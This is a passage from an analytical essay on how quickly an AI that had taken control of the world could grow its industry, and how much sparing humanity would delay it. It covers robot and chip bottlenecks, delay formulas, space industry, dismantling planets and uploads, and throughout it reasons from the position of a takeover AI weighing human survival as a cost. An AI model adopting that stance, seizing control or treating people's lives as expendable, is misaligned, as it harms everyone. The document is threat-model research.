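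An AI that took control now would therefore have to rely on people at first or start with very few robots. Shulman suggests it could direct human workers through their phones while it converted the car industry, which handles enough material each year, by weight, for a billion human-sized robots. But weight is a poor guide to how many robots the industry could make, because each one needs at least twenty precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. By Denain and Rivière's figures, the world makes about 17 million reducers a year, and a billion robots would need more than a thousand times as many.

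Denain and Rivière think producing five to ten million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a surge in demand. They assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so a superintelligence could probably do better. Still, new factories take six to nine months to build even in China with unlimited spending, and more than two years in most Western countries.

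### The sceptics' case

A shortage of robot parts would mainly slow the start of the expansion. Other objections concern later growth, when the AI has plenty of robots but something else holds it back.

Advanced computer chips are a good candidate for a bottleneck because they depend on extremely complicated machines, and Shulman mentions that some of the parts come from a single supplier. A reader of the first part of Binder's series thought chip production might become the main bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling, though he doubted it would prevent fast growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated industry needs, and that the AI could compensate for long construction times by building more capacity. He also said he had not investigated the problem in detail and that his tables might hide it inside a larger sector. This seems to be the most serious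 gap in his estimates, because a missing machine can stop production even if it is a small part of the total cost.

Mines look like less of a problem. As the AI used up the best ores, it would need perhaps two or three times as much equipment to produce each tonne of copper or nickel. According to Binder, this would lower the annual growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar or nuclear power at the costs he expects for 2030 would lower his annual growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.45 or 0.50. The industry would then double in about a year and a half, before any allowance for build time.

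At 100 terawatts, about five times today's energy use, the faster solar power system would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. At 1,000 terawatts, nearly six doublings from today's energy use, the system would take about 90% of known copper reserves, so minerals might become a nuisance at about the same time as heat.

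Permits delay many power stations and factories today, which is a strong reason to doubt that an economy controlled by people could grow rapidly. An AI that had already taken control would not need permits, so this delay would not apply to it.

The most general criticism came from someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. They wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. That is fair, since people might consume more or decide that such growth is too dangerous. Much of this uncertainty disappears if an AI has control and wants to grow, but it is still unclear whether hundreds of industries could expand together as smoothly as they do in a calculation.

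### Three cases

In the slow case, industry doubles every two years, using present methods but giving up fossil fuels. In the middle case, it doubles every six months with methods people already know, as in Binder's central estimate. In the fast case, it doubles every four weeks, which requires new designs throughout the economy. The middle case has much better support than the fast one, because the calculation behind the fast one covers only the energy supply.

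All three cases start with industry already growing at full speed, and reaching that point could take years. Binder estimates that with present methods, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the AI were no faster, it would complete its seventh doubling after 16 years in the slow case, eight and a half in the middle case and a little over six in the fast case. A superintelligence could probably shorten this early period, and much of it would already be over if people had built millions of robots before the AI took control.

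The table gives the time an industry would take, after reaching full speed, to double seven times and ten times. At seven doublings, an AI that wanted people to go on living in the open would have to slow down. At ten, the heat would eventually make the surface lethal. In the fast case, the ocean would warm so slowly that most of the damage would come after the tenth doubling.

| Case | Doubling time | What it requires | Seven doublings | Ten doublings |
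|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 years | Present methods without fossil fuels | 14 years | 20 years |
| Middle | 6 months | Known methods, chosen for fast growth | 3.5 years | 5 years |
| Fast | 4 weeks | New designs, with chips and robots keeping pace | About 6 months | About 9 months |

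## How early restraint turns into a delay

An AI that gives up half of Earth's industry on the first day falls one doubling time behind. It also has half as much of everything as it otherwise would for as long as it keeps growing. People who consider sparing Earth a large sacrifice tend to focus on the missing half, while those who consider it a small one tend to focus on the delay.

### A smaller start

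If industry starts with capacity *R*₀ and doubles every *T* years, its capacity after *t* years is

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Suppose restraint leaves the AI only a share *s* of the starting base but doesn't affect its growth afterwards. The restrained AI has to grow from *sR*₀ to *R*₀ before it reaches the point where an unrestrained AI would have begun. From there it follows the same path, so it stays behind by exactly the time this took:

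delay = *T* log₂(1/*s*).

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to grow by a factor of 1/*s*. Giving up half the base requires one extra doubling to make up the loss, and giving up 99% requires 6.6, because 6.6 doublings make something about a hundred times larger. The table applies the formula to three cases, with industry doubling every two years in the slow case, every six months in the middle case and every four weeks in the fast case.

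| Share of the base the AI keeps | Doublings lost | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | Nearly 4 months | 4 weeks | 4 days |
| 50% | 1 | 2 years | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 20 months | 3 months |
| 1% | 6.6 | 13 years | 3.3 years | 6 months |
| One millionth | 19.9 | 40 years | 10 years | 18 months |

The last row is optimistic, since a millionth of the world's industry probably wouldn't include a chip factory and might not be able to grow at all. But as long as the remaining base still works, even a drastic cut delays growth by a fairly small number of doublings.

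While both AIs are growing, the restrained one never catches up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes this point about nations. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio will still be eight to one in a century. Similarly, an AI that starts with half the base has half the factories, energy and probes it could have had on any given date.

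This changes when growth reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Reaching it from today's energy use would take 44 doublings, or about 22 years in the middle case. An AI that starts with half the base gets there six months later, and from then on it has as much power as the unrestrained AI would. Its only permanent loss is the energy it didn't collect in the meantime, about six months of the Sun's full output. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so the loss is about one part in ten billion of its remaining output. Redwood Research likewise expects the slowdown to be the main way that keeping people alive would reduce an AI's resources.

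A sacrifice of fixed size delays the AI much more if it comes early. Suppose the AI hands over, once, as much industrial capacity as the whole world has today. If its own industry is twice that size, it gives up half of what it has and loses six months in the middle case. If it waits until its industry is 64 times that size, it loses four days, and at a thousand times, about six hours. The reply that the AI starts on Earth relies on this arithmetic. An AI that cares slightly about people also has a reason here to put off its generosity, although people need food from the first week.

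A sudden loss of output delays growth in the same way as a smaller start. Forethought imagines a country whose output falls to a third of its previous level when it cuts off trade to gain economic dominance. The country would need 1.6 doublings to recover, which would take eleven days if its economy doubled every week, as Forethought thinks might eventually happen.

### Slower growth

Restraint could also make each doubling take longer. If the doubling time rises from *T* to *T*′, then over *n* doublings

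delay = *n*(*T*′ − *T*).

Even a small difference in doubling time can cause a long delay, because *n* can be large. If restraint lengthened the doubling time from six months to seven until the solar swarm was complete, the 44 doublings would take 44 extra months, or about 3.7 years. That is a longer delay than the AI would face if it gave up 99% of its starting base. The gap in power would also widen as growth continued, and when the unrestrained AI completed its swarm, the restrained one would have about an eightieth as much power. If the slowdown lasted for only the first seven doublings, the delay would be seven months.

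Supporting people could slow growth because the AI can't reinvest what it spends on them. The factories in the earlier example are worth $100 billion, produce $90 billion of goods a year and grow by $64 billion in the first year. If the AI gave people 1% of output forever, the first year's growth would fall to $63.1 billion. Each doubling would take five to six days longer, which would add up to a delay of about eight months over 44 doublings.

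A stable population, however, needs roughly the same amount every year, not 1% of an industry that is growing trillions of times larger. If the AI gave people a fixed $0.9 billion a year, the total delay would be only eight days. The AI could cover this by setting aside $1.4 billion worth of factories at the start. At a growth rate of 64% a year, these would expand by $0.9 billion a year, and the AI could give people that increase indefinitely. The fixed upkeep therefore delays expansion as much as starting with a slightly smaller industrial base would. If upkeep took half of the industry's initial growth, it would delay expansion by one doubling time, just as giving up half the base would.

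An AI that wanted to lose as little as possible would promise people a fixed amount rather than a percentage. People might prefer the percentage, which would make them extremely rich, but they don't need it to survive.

### A cap on Earth's industry

The heat limit eventually forces the AI to stop expanding on Earth and grow somewhere else, though it doesn't reduce the starting base or slow the first few doublings. The formula below is a deliberately simple model of the delay such a cap would cause, and it does not come from the literature.

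Let *C*_low be the capacity at which a restrained AI stops expanding on Earth, and *C*_high the capacity at which an unrestrained AI would do so. Industry doubles every *T*_earth on Earth and every *T*_space in space. Both AIs reach *C*_low on the same day. The unrestrained AI then grows to *C*_high at Earth's pace, while the restrained AI has to cover the same distance at the pace of space industry. Beyond *C*_high both grow in space at the same rate, so the gap between them stays fixed:

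delay = (*T*_space − *T*_earth) × log₂(*C*_high/*C*_low).

Suppose industry doubles every 6 months on Earth and every 12 months in space, and an unrestrained AI would grow Earth's industry to 100 times the cap. That growth takes 6.6 doublings. The restrained AI has to do them in space, where each takes 6 months longer, so the total delay is about 40 months, or 3.3 years.

A ratio of one hundred is reasonable to try. After seven doublings from today, industry on Earth would use about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ watts, and people could still live outdoors. A hundred times that is twice the sunlight Earth absorbs, and even an AI with no interest in people would have some trouble cooling its machines at that level. An AI that took the planet apart could exceed that level. The table gives the delay for several ratios, assuming industry on Earth doubles every six months.

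| *C*_high/*C*_low | Space industry doubles every 6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 3 months | 20 months | 5 years |
| 100 | None | 7 months | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 | None | 13 months | 6.6 years | 20 years |

The cap delays the AI only to the extent that industry grows faster on Earth than in space. If growth is equally fast in space, even a very low cap causes no delay, because the AI can carry on there at the same pace. If growth is faster in space, an unrestrained AI would want to leave early too. Paul Christiano, in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, called it complicated to work out how much keeping Earth livable would slow an AI, since the answer depends so much on how growth unfolds. In this model, most of that difficulty comes from *T*_space.

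The model assumes that all capacity built on Earth converts into capacity in space. If nine-tenths were lost in the move instead, the delay would be unchanged, because the unrestrained AI would lose the same fraction when it moved. It also doesn't matter if industry on Earth keeps running at the cap and exports everything it makes, because the unrestrained AI would get the same help from its own, larger industry.

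One estimate suggests that growth in space could be quick. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* how long it would take to turn Mercury into a solar swarm, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that a tenth of the energy goes into launching material, that half of the planet's material is usable, and that turning it into working collectors in orbit takes five years. The new collectors supply energy to launch more material. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

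The finished swarm has about 4 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the original panels. The area therefore doubles 55 times in 31 years, or about once every seven months, even though each batch takes five years. The panels sit so close to the Sun that in those five years they collect hundreds of times the energy used to make them. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the details hardly matter once this feedback loop is running.

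If industry in space doubled every seven months, the hundredfold cap would cause a delay of about seven months instead of 3.3 years. But the calculation for Mercury mainly concerns energy and raw material. It assumes that automated factories can make everything else the project needs, including computers and mining machines. The fastest estimates for Earth rely on the same assumption, and it is their weak point.

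### Where the formulas fail

In the worst case, a restrained AI could never expand beyond Earth, and its industry would stay at the cap. This could happen if it couldn't build a self-sufficient industry in space, or if leaving Earth required something that would kill the people it was trying to spare. If only the unrestrained AI could leave, the delay would be infinite. If neither could, the restrained AI would have a hundredth of the other's capacity forever.

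A less extreme problem is that a space industry may have to reach a certain size before it can grow by itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a machine able to copy itself could weigh as little as 30 grams, with 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper limit. The things people have already made weigh about two billion times as much as the larger machine, so an industry at the heat cap could easily supply the material for it. The time it takes to copy itself is more worrying. The 500-tonne figure comes from a probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would take 500 years to make a copy, mainly because it gathers fuel slowly. If nothing in space could copy itself faster, a hundredfold cap would delay expansion by over 3,000 years.

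The minimum size of a self-sufficient space industry would cause serious delay only if it exceeded what a capped industry on Earth could build in a reasonable time. Suppose the industry on Earth could double in six months but has reached its cap, and the smallest workable space industry is ten times its size. Producing at a constant rate, the capped industry would need about seven years to make all the parts. An unrestrained AI would need less than two, because it could keep adding factories during that time. Nobody knows how large a self-sufficient industry has to be, but ten times an industry that already uses over a hundred times as much energy as the world does today seems very large.

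The formula for a cap also fails if restraint continues to slow the AI after it leaves Earth. The delay then grows with every doubling, and over many doublings even a small lasting slowdown can add up to years.

All these formulas assume that the doubling time stays constant. Forethought considers a world in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, because output buys more labour, including the labour that improves technology. It uses the equation

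*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

in which the growth rate is proportional to output *Y*, and *k* is a constant. An initial lead then widens, since whoever is ahead also grows faster. For an AI that starts with a share *s* of the base, the delay becomes

delay = (1/*g*₀)(1/*s* − 1),

where *g*₀ = *kY*₀ is the unrestrained AI's growth rate at the start. If that rate corresponds to a doubling time of six months, giving up half the base costs almost nine months instead of six, which is not a dramatic change. Giving up 99% costs 71 years instead of 3.3, because the smaller industry starts out growing at a hundredth of the speed.

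Forethought's most convincing objection to one country outgrowing the world is that lagging countries can copy the leader's technology. A restrained AI has nobody to copy, since the unrestrained AI exists only as a comparison. But a superintelligence does much of its inventing by thinking, and it could give up most of its factories while keeping most of its computers. The equation also gives infinite output at *t* = 1/(*kY*₀), so some limit must stop the acceleration before then. The figure of 71 years is therefore an extreme, but when growth accelerates, deep cuts at the start still cause a much longer delay than the simple formula suggests.

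### An earlier start in exchange for Earth

If restraint delays the AI, people might be able to bargain for their survival by offering to shorten the delay. Someone proposed this in *What's the contingency plan if we get AGI tomorrow?*, a LessWrong thread about what to do if a company is going to switch on a probably misaligned superintelligence within 24 hours. Humanity would help the AI begin colonizing space sooner, or at least not get in its way. In return the AI would spare Earth and provide fusion technology, so that people could stay alive after it dismantled the Sun.

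The proposal sets the price at ten minutes, the time in which the Virgo Supercluster radiates the equivalent of Earth's mass. To decide whether the AI comes out ahead, it compares two growth curves. With human help, the AI starts earlier but grows more slowly at first, because it can't use Earth freely. With human resistance, it starts later but takes whatever it wants. The early part of the curves is irrelevant to an AI that cares only about its eventual resources. The bargain is worthwhile if, at every sufficiently late time *t*,

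progress with help at *t* ≥ progress with resistance at *t* + 10 minutes.

This is the right comparison for a patient AI, and it shows how much help people would have to offer. If their help lets the AI start a time *h* earlier, and sparing Earth delays it by *d*, the curve with help ends up ahead by *h* − *d*. That lead has to be at least ten minutes to make up for the loss of Earth's matter. The delay *d* is much harder to make up than those ten minutes. The proposal also considers all the galaxies the AI could reach, about a billion by its reading of Armstrong and Sandberg. Earth's mass is worth well under a thousandth of a second of their combined light.

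Under the proposal, help would let the first spacecraft leave days sooner. A three-day head start would make up for losing about 1% of the starting base in the middle case and about 7% in the fast case. It would be far too small to make up for a cap that delayed the AI by three years, although it might be enough if industry grew as fast in space as on Earth.

One objection to the proposal in this thread was that the AI starts on Earth. Another was that people can't predict the AI's behaviour well enough to make this kind of trade with it. The proposal includes the caveat that the two sides would take very different risks, since the AI would have to trust humanity for ten minutes, and humanity the AI forever.

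Its author defended the idea with an analogy from *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player tries to infect the world with a disease. Getting one case across a border early can help more than starting with 100,000 infected people instead of one. By the formula for a smaller start, 100,000 cases are 16.6 doublings ahead of one, so the early crossing must be worth more than that. This makes sense if the disease will soon run out of people to infect at home or the border will soon close. An AI facing a tight cap on Earth would have a similar reason to get its first machines into space early, but a game is weak evidence of how strong that reason would be.

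The author then listed what would have to be true for the bargain to work. The AI would need to be far better than people at spaceflight, able to reach the Moon within hours and the Sun within a day, so that it could soon replace the material it gave up on Earth. But on the ground it would have to be weak enough at first that people could reliably stop it from launching anything, or it would not need their permission. The people in charge would also have to recognise that they would eventually lose, start negotiating at once, and either organise much of the economy to help or prevent everyone else from interfering. The author came to think this combination unlikely and agreed that the negotiation would probably fail.

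## How soon industry could leave Earth

An AI with most of its machines in space would lose little by leaving Earth alone. To reach that point, it would have to launch machines, fly them to another body, set up a factory there that can build more factories, and wait for the factories to multiply. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), almost nobody has worked out how long projects like this would take AIs. People have thought hard about how capable AIs might become, but much less about how difficult it is to build a solar swarm. A few engineering studies exist, though most concern human space programmes.

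### Launching the first machines

An object escapes Earth's gravity if it leaves at about 11.2 kilometres per second. At that speed each kilogram has a kinetic energy of ½*v*², or 6.3 × 10⁷ joules, roughly the energy in two kilograms of coal. If the AI delivered 10¹³ watts to its cargo, about half of the world's present energy use, it could lift 160 tonnes a second, or 14 million tonnes a day. That power is only 0.4% of the 2.4 × 10¹⁵ watts that industry on Earth could use while people still lived outdoors.

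Rockets need far more energy than this minimum because they burn most of their propellant lifting the rest of it. A hydrogen rocket uses around 15 kilograms of propellant for every kilogram that escapes. The total energy, including what it takes to make the fuel and the rocket, might be ten times the minimum, still only 4% of the energy available at the heat limit. The exhaust could be a worse problem. Launching fourteen million tonnes of cargo a day would release about 200 million tonnes of steam daily, and the stratosphere holds only about 1.4 billion tonnes of water. An AI that wanted to keep the climate livable would have to launch much less by rocket, or find a way to fire cargo through the atmosphere with electric launchers.

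Even a hundredth of that amount would be enormous by present standards. Rockets now carry a few thousand tonnes a year into orbit, most of it to low orbits. Google and SpaceX are among the companies planning data centres in orbit, but they would build the satellites and chips on Earth. Manufacturing from material found beyond Earth has barely begun. NASA's MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023.

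The Moon is about three days away. A direct flight to Mercury takes three and a half months, although space agencies usually choose roundabout routes that take years but save fuel. Fuel-efficient flights to Mars take eight or nine months and can leave only every 26 months, and the asteroid belt is more than a year away. Flight time delays expansion only once, while a slow doubling time delays it at every doubling.

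### A first factory on the Moon

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, gives a detailed plan for a lunar factory. The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control at first. Together, the machines would turn lunar soil into about four kilograms of parts an hour.

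These machines can't copy themselves, and the machines they build are worse. The second generation is made of crude alloys and weighs two and a half times as much for the same work. Later generations improve, and in a few decades lunar industry goes through something like the development from the 1700s to the present. Computer chips come from Earth until the fifth generation, and the sixth makes everything it needs.

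The plan takes about 20 years and requires between 12 and 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth. The smaller amount leaves the Moon with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 robots, while the larger amount, combined with faster manufacturing, leaves it with 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots. In the faster version, industry doubles about twelve times, or once every 20 months. Metzger and colleagues then suppose that energy use triples every year, doubling every seven and a half months. At that rate it would overtake that of the United States in 11 years and exceed it a millionfold 12 years later. The tripling is an extrapolation, and they describe their whole assessment as very rough.

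In Metzger and colleagues' model, the most important factor is how much the machines weigh relative to how fast they make parts. The 3D printers then on sale made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour, so each generation of machines would have taken as long as ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues want printers at least four times faster, and suggest casting most parts in moulds instead of printing them. If the solar panels worked for 40% of the lunar month instead of 70%, growth by the end of the plan would be less than a tenth as large.

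The plan starts small because launching was expensive, at around $10,000 per kilogram to low orbit. Metzger and colleagues rule out sending a complete modern industry because launching that much mass would cost too much. An AI near the heat limit would not have this problem. If machines are a hundredth of the trillion tonnes of things people have made, the AI could launch the equivalent of all the world's machines in two years, at 14 million tonnes a day. It could skip the plan's crude early generations of machines, and it wouldn't need people to operate the robots.

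The AI would still need factories that can make all of their own parts from local material, which engineers call full closure. Chips are the hardest part to make. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) describes robots made of 95% to 99% asteroid material. The rest is a small supply of "vitamins" from Earth, which runs out after 3,000 robots. The design uses simple mechanical control wherever possible, because semiconductors require very pure materials and micrometre precision. In an essay for the space blog Centauri Dreams, Tolley also expects advanced chips to limit self-copying spacecraft at first.

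For a human space programme, importing even the chips eventually becomes unaffordable, because the amount needed grows exponentially with the industry. This need would limit an AI less if it could launch millions of tonnes a day. If 1% of each machine had to come from Earth, importing 14 million tonnes a day would supply 1.4 billion tonnes of new machines a day. The AI would run short of chip factories on Earth long before it ran short of launchers.

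*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes simpler machines made mainly from common lunar minerals, supplemented with recycled chemicals and some asteroid material. It recommends nuclear fission over solar power because a lunar night lasts about two weeks. Such a factory might well be slower than one that used the best technology, but it would need fewer kinds of machine to copy itself.

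Nobody has built a self-replicating factory. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) warns that there is no way to know how long it would take, and that the technology may be far beyond anything people can now imagine. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) cites several NASA-funded studies that found simple self-copying machines feasible. It says useful ones would need a lot of computing power and very sophisticated manufacturing, and suggests having a factory make a larger share of its own parts as it grows. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) expects a self-supporting space industry to take several decades to establish, partly so that humanity can spread the cost. An AI could ignore the cost and probably shorten the research, but its machines would still have to work in vacuum, dust and extreme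 temperatures, and it might discover some problems only after sending the machines there.

### Mercury and the solar swarm

Mercury is a better place than the Moon to build a solar swarm. It is rich in metal and has almost no atmosphere, and launching a kilogram takes about nine million joules, a seventh of the figure for Earth. Although Mercury is much smaller than Earth, it intercepts about as much sunlight because it is closer to the Sun. An AI that covered Mercury in solar panels could therefore replace the sunlight that falls on Earth before putting any collectors in orbit.

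In Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan for Mercury, the collectors send a third of the sunlight they catch back to the planet as usable power. Each square kilometre of collectors supplies about three billion watts. A tenth of that power goes into launching material, enough to lift around five million tonnes in five years. Half of this material is usable, which is enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors at 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the weight of an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Power rises in steps every five years at first, as each batch of collectors starts work, and the steps later merge into smooth exponential growth.

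The 31 years begin only once the technology exists. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually imitate anything found in nature and automate any task, and they expect self-copying machines and artificial intelligence within "the next few millennia". They aimed to show that known physics allows the project, and they say it is much harder to estimate when anyone could build such machines. A superintelligence might develop the technology quickly, but the calculation provides no evidence of how quickly.

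Other schedules are slower. In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), a swarm built from Mars takes about fifty years from the first spacecraft's departure to supply as much power as humanity used in 2019. The swarm around Mercury would pass that level within about a decade. IFLScience's *Humanity Could Make Our Own Dyson Swarm* repeats a Forbes figure that dismantling Mercury would take 174 years if the builders used less energy at the start. The schedules differ largely in how much of the new power goes into building more collectors, and an AI that cared only about growth would use nearly all of it that way.

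### Mercury would melt

Heat is a more serious problem for the 31-year schedule. Near the end, the swarm would send a large share of the Sun's power to Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a Substack essay, calculates that the Sun's whole output would heat the planet to 97,000 K. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K, and even tantalum hafnium carbide, one of the most heat-resistant materials known, melts at about 4,000 K.

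The essay supposes that every joule spent on lifting material leaves one joule of heat on the surface. On that basis, the time to take Mercury apart depends on how hot the surface can get:

- At 4,000 K it takes about 50 years.
- At 2,000 K it takes about 850 years.
- At 1,000 K it takes nearly 14,000 years.

This is generous to the plan, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting. Each joule of lifting could therefore come with up to nine joules of heat.

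The essay considers several ways to avoid the heat problem. Storing the heat inside Mercury would melt the whole planet in a few hours at full power. A more promising idea is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and have a passing satellite catch it, so that much of the heat ends up in the satellite. The simplest is to build thinner collectors. If they were made of iron five micrometres thick, the swarm would need about 1% of Mercury, and lifting that much at 2,000 K would take 14 years. The AI could also mine asteroids, which are easier to take apart and have more surface area per unit of mass to shed heat. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but that might be enough for a thin swarm. It is less clear whether such thin sheets would keep their shape.

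The heat problem therefore rules out a thick swarm in 31 years, but it has much less effect on when industry could leave Earth. At 2,000 K, Mercury could give off about 28,000 times as much heat as industry on Earth could release at the heat limit. An AI could make Mercury its main base and double its industry there many more times before the planet became too hot to work on.

### Taking Earth apart

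The AI could not take apart Earth or Mars for material in its first years, though the LessWrong version of the reply assumes it could do so soon. The energy needed to pull a body apart against its own gravity, called its binding energy, is 3*GM*²/5*R* for a uniform sphere of mass *M* and radius *R*, where *G* is the gravitational constant. This gives 2.2 × 10³² joules for Earth, but the planet's dense core raises the true figure to about 2.5 × 10³². The table compares Earth's binding energy with that of other bodies. The middle column assumes slightly less power than Earth absorbs from the Sun, and both time columns assume that all the energy goes into lifting.

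| Body | Binding energy | Time at 10¹⁷ watts | Time at the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10²⁵ J | 24 years | A fifth of a second |
| The Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | About 40,000 years | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 570,000 years | 80 minutes |
| Mars | 4.9 × 10³⁰ J | 1.5 million years | 3.6 hours |
| Earth | 2.5 × 10³² J | 79 million years | About a week |

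Larger planets would take even more energy to dismantle. The physicist Freeman Dyson estimated that taking apart and rearranging a planet the size of Jupiter would use 800 years of the Sun's energy output, according to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008).

The one-week estimate for Earth is too short because it ignores heat. If Earth's surface stayed at 2,000 K and each joule used for lifting left one joule of heat behind, dismantling the planet would take about 17,000 years. Even that pace would require about 10²¹ watts, which is a few millionths of the Sun's output but nearly 8,000 times the sunlight Earth absorbs. To finish in about two years, the AI would need 1% of the Sun's output and a way to keep its machines from melting.

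In the early years, the crust is the only part of Earth an AI could use in bulk, and it would have to use most of that material on the ground, because launching just the top kilometre of the land would take nearly 8,000 years at 10¹⁷ watts. An AI that spared Earth during the bootstrap phase would therefore give up ore, building sites and room for waste heat, but not the value of the planet's full 6 × 10²¹ tonnes, most of which it could not yet use.

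### When Earth stops being the only base

How soon the bootstrap phase ends depends mainly on how many machines the AI sends into space and how fast they multiply. The table shows how long industry in space would take to match an Earth industry that had stopped growing at the heat limit. The seven-month doubling time comes from the Mercury model, and the 20-month doubling time comes from the faster version of the lunar plan.

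| Initial industry in space, as a share of Earth's | Doubling every 7 months | Every 12 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 8 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| One millionth | 12 years | 20 years | 33 years |

A ten-thousandth would be about 130 million tonnes, if machines are a hundredth of the weight of everything people have made and their weight grows in proportion to energy use. The AI could launch this in nine days at 14 million tonnes a day, or in two and a half years at a hundredth of that rate. If industry on Earth doubled every six months, it would reach the heat limit in three and a half years at full speed, and industry in space would overtake it roughly eight to thirteen years later. If new designs allowed industry to double every four weeks in space as well, it would overtake industry on Earth in about a year.

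An AI might do better to wait before sending most of its machines to space. If they double every six months on Earth and every year in space, a thousand tonnes of machines would become 128,000 tonnes in three and a half years on Earth, but only about 11,000 tonnes in space. The AI would then gain by keeping them on Earth until it reaches the heat limit and moving a large part of its industry at once. It would still have reason to send a few early to find out what breaks. An unrestrained AI would have the same reason to wait and could keep growing on Earth for longer, so a cap on Earth's industry causes a delay when growth in space is slower.

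Growing from the heat limit on Earth to the Sun's full output would take another 37 doublings, or about 22 years if each takes seven months. After that, the AI would need other stars to keep growing. Nachtrieb and Smith note that exponential growth must end by the time the frontier would have to expand faster than light.

### Sending probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in Six Hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm could use six hours of the Sun's output to launch two fusion-powered probes at every galaxy within the probes' reach. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of it fuel to slow down from 80% of the speed of light, and carries the paper's 30-gram self-copying machine. Electromagnetic launchers at the swarm accelerate the probes, so they carry no fuel for departure.

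The AI could start launching probes before it finished the swarm. With 1% of the collectors in place, the launches would take 25 days. Industry on Earth could also power them in principle, but using all the energy the heat limit allows, it would take nine days to launch one probe, and the plan calls for about 1.5 billion.

The six-hour figure depends on a tiny payload. At Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit of 500 tonnes, the same launches would take 11,400 years. An AI that could shrink the payload would gain far more time than it could lose through a few years of restraint on Earth.

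Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest part of the design. A dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed. If large grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way.

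## How much delay each way of sparing people would cause

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have each guessed how long sparing humanity would delay an AI's expansion, Christiano in his 2023 reply to Soares, and Greenblatt in Redwood Research's 2025 notes on deaths after an AI takeover and in the comments under them.

| What the AI does | Whose estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps people alive, in shelters if necessary | Greenblatt | Probably under a month, very likely under a year |
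| Keeps Earth livable | Christiano | Nearer a month than a year |
| Keeps Earth livable while industry grows extremely fast | Christiano | Hours or days |
| Avoids destroying Earth and does more of its growing in space | Greenblatt | Under three years, probably under one |

Christiano thought a delay of hours or days followed from the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, but he finds those views implausible. Neither he nor Greenblatt published a calculation, so their figures are informed guesses. The delay formulas show what would have to be true for each guess to be right.

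### Uploads

To keep people as uploads, the AI has to reach everyone before its industry kills them, scan their brains and store the scans. Greenblatt doesn't estimate the delay, but he thinks the AI might lose about a trillionth of its eventual resources this way, and would probably lose less than a billionth by preserving Earth. If a year's delay loses about a billionth, losing a trillionth corresponds to a delay of about nine hours.

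In the middle case, where industry doubles every six months, giving up 0.14% of its industry would put an AI nine hours behind. After six doublings, that 0.14% would equal about a tenth of all the industry in the world today. That might well be enough to collect and preserve eight billion brains, but scanning them is much harder. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of one plan for uploading people, Logan Collins estimates that scanning a single human brain with X-rays from a particle accelerator would take about a year. The world's few dozen suitable accelerators, each scanning one brain at a time, would need more than a hundred million years to scan them all.

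A superintelligence would presumably find a faster way to scan brains. It could also preserve them immediately and scan them decades later, when it had industry to spare. Eight billion brains weigh only about 11 million tonnes, so storage would be easy. Nobody knows how much of a person would survive in a preserved brain.

Greenblatt thinks keeping people's bodies alive would be between one and a thousand times as great a burden on an AI as uploading them. A commenter doubted this, since an AI could store uploaded people without ever running them, whereas bodies need support for generations. Greenblatt replied that a patient AI loses most from the initial delay. It has to round people up in either case, then scan them or build shelters for them. He expects the two delays to be short and similar in length.

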